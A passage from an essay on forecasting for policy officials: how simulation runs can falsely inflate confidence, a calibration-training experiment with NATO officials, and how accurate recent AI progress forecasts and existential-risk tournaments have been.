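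Suppose a model gives the event a 25% chance by 2030, but the true chance is 60%. (These numbers are invented.) The official has no idea at first and considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible. She then runs the model, and the event happens in exactly a quarter of the runs. If she mistakes the runs for real experience and applies Bayes' rule, her beliefs change like this:

| Runs | Runs in which the event happens by 2030 | Her estimate | Her 95% range |
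|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 3% to 98% |
| 20 | 5 | 27% | 11% to 47% |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 18% to 34% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 22% to 28% |

Her range included the true value before she started, but after 20 runs it no longer does, even though she has read the model correctly. Each further run makes her more confident in the wrong number.

She would avoid this if she treated the model's reliability as a separate question. If she thinks this model, which puts the chance at 25%, and a rival, which puts it at 60%, are equally likely to be right, her estimate is 42.5%. She should still say 42.5% after running the first model a thousand times, because the runs would have looked the same whichever model was right.

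She would learn more from a single real outcome. If the event happens by 2030, her confidence in the rival model should rise from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25), or about 71%. If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.75), or about 35%. A designer could at least show the doubt about which model is right by having each run pick one of the two at random and name it on the screen.

Professional forecasters can also become more confident because of their models' results. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive from three trends: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, AI company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The dates were close together, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But all three methods fed into the same model of AI progress, and the same people chose the parameters. They acknowledge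 that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Three months later, they moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher much earlier.

### Does brief training make officials less overconfident?

The standard way to reduce overconfidence is calibration training, in which people state probabilities, learn how often they were right, and try again. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested a much shorter substitute on 1,894 national security officials. They were military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending military colleges.

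Each official gave the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements concerned the present, so Friedman could score the answers immediately. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. On such statements, their average Brier score was:

0.57 × 0.10² + 0.43 × 0.90² ≈ 0.354

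Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280 overall, and 68% did worse than 0.250. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled it out. If they had made every answer less certain, 96% of them would have scored better. They were even more overconfident in a smaller set of forecasts about future events.

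Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short explanation before they started and 643 to start without it. The explanation said that earlier groups had been overconfident and included a chart of their results. Officials who read it, which took about two minutes, had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but it closed only about two fifths of the gap to 0.250, the score they would have received by answering 50 percent every time.

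About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution, so the officials had mostly learned to lower their confidence and had barely improved at separating true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey only once and may have forgotten the lesson a week later. Friedman says researchers need repeated surveys to distinguish lasting skill from a temporary effect.

The training also covered the officials' own guesses, not their reading of someone else's forecast. It could still help an official who rejects an AI forecast because she is too sure of her own view. But Friedman's advice to treat an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10% would be dangerous with very small risks. It makes sense for his statements, because those that officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. An official who applied it to the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction would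 raise that estimate about a hundredfold. Her practice questions would need to include rare events as well as events that are about as likely as not.

The wording of practice questions matters too. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should total 100%, but across 280 questions they totaled 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons for a statement than against it. An official could similarly overestimate the chance that a capability will arrive before her rule is ready, just because someone asked her for that chance rather than the chance that the rule would come first. A count that shows both sides, such as "the capability comes first in 5 futures and the rule in 15", makes this mistake harder to make.

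### How accurate have recent AI forecasts been?

Some AI questions are answered within a year or two and can supply some of the missing feedback on accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. Most of them had a professional or academic background in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

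| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
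| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on revenue and public concern, which are closer to what a ministry needs to know.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a longer period. By September 2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022, superforecasters gave four AI results that later happened an average chance of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

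An official might conclude that she should trust the experts about AI. Suppose she starts with no preference and treats the four results as independent. Each one favours the experts by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities, and together they give:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would make her more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guides, but that overstates the evidence, because all four results largely reflect language models improving faster than people expected. The results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and each alone favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

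The tournament does give officials a reason to listen to forecasters. Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, and the median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. An official who trusts her own guess about the next few years over a panel's median is probably making a mistake.

The AI 2027 scenario is another source of feedback because it contains dated predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

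The 65% depends on several choices by the forecasters, who graded their own predictions. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph they originally published contained an error. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that a very low score for AI's effect on research speed came mostly from a changed view of where that effect had started.

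In August, the AI Futures Project dropped some of the older predictions and put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. It also counted the scenario's section on China in mid-2026 as a miss, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI projects. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded, from METR's estimate, that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. Within nine months, an official following these grades would have read that reality was well behind the scenario, a little behind it and, on one important measure, ahead of it.

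### Why are early results weak evidence about distant ones?

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will outperform people at every task. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can predict fast progress on benchmarks and still think this will take decades, because she thinks benchmarks measure little of what makes people useful at work. A correct forecast of a benchmark score therefore doesn't show whose timeline is right.

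Forecasters also disagree about how far AI has already come. One of the methods that the AI Futures Project used in August starts from how many times faster programmers work with AI. It assumes that this speedup, minus one, doubles at a steady rate, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the wait is:

Months = 5 × log₂(19 / (current speedup − 1))

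| Estimate of the current speedup | Speedup | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range in a METR study | 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate | 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff | 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figure was too low, because people who find AI useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated. Uncertainty about the present is therefore enough to move the date by 20 months, even if everyone accepts the formula. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about self-reinforcing growth, where small differences in acceleration can lead to very different dates.

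Changing the definition of success can have a large effect on a forecast too. In April, Kokotajlo reduced the task length he thought an automated coder must be able to handle from three years to one year, because a new model had impressed him. He estimates that the task length AI can handle doubles every four months. The figures from Kokotajlo and colleagues imply that the new definition alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

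Judging forecasts by short-range accuracy can even favor always predicting no change. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that did this, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. An official who chose her adviser by this record would choose the rule, even though it would never predict a sudden change, which is what she most wants to know about.

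None of this feedback has helped with forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

The official can't learn who is right about extinction by waiting, either. Suppose she thinks the experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, the only outcome anyone could observe, her confidence in the experts' number should fall only from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.9962), or 49.3%.

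Questions about arrival dates are more promising, because some of them will provide evidence within a few years about which group forecasts better. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't. The official will get this answer in 2030, the year her rule is due.
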